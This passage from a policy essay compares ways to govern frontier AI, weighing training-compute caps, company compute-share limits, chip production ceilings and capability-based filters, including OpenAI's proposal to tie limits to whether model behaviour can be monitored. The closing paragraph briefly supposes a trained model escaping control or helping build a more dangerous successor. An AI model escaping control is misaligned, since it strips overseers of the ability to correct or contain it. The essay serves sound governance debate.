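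The contrast comes partly from the choice to leave the yield limit unchanged. The 1-kiloton limit that American politicians proposed in the 1980s was also close to the level below which seismologists could not reliably detect tests, but they could choose whether to go that low. As training methods improve, governments must either lower a compute cap or accept more capable models.

### Limits on total compute and on chips

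Some proposals limit how much compute a developer has or how it uses the total, so splitting the work into smaller runs does not help it avoid the limit. Three of the four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that name thresholds also limit processing speed. Licensing or monitoring begins at levels ranging from 16 H100s to about 1,000 H100s (10^18 FLOP per second).

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. The cap would cover experiments on algorithms and data as well as final training runs. Companies would log every job on their chips, and an independent auditor would check the totals. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They consider that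 too short to prevent disaster and would use the year to prepare a more lasting agreement. Barnett's study suggests another reason for caution, since 15% of a large company's chips is far more than most past inventions required.

Governments could also limit the supply of chips. The draft treaty allows a ceiling on yearly production of AI chips, so that no country can stockpile them and then leave the agreement. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of a research group, proposes ending production of chips that can train new models while continuing to make chips that can only run approved ones. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. It concedes that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on one computer.

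### The case for a filter instead

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a filter to select which models to test. Governments could run this filter without banning research or inspecting every large cluster, and could correct an outdated threshold later.

OpenAI has also proposed limits that depend on what models can do. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. That kind of prediction barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the limits would have to rely mostly on other tests.

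The choice between a cap and a filter depends mainly on what happens after someone trains a dangerous model. If its developer can keep the weights secure and add effective safeguards, testing the finished model is enough, and a cap is hard to justify. If the model could escape control or help build a more dangerous successor, the tests come too late. Supporters of a cap have a good argument that nobody can reliably undo such a mistake, but they have much less evidence that governments could enforce the research limits needed to keep a cap effective for more than a few years.
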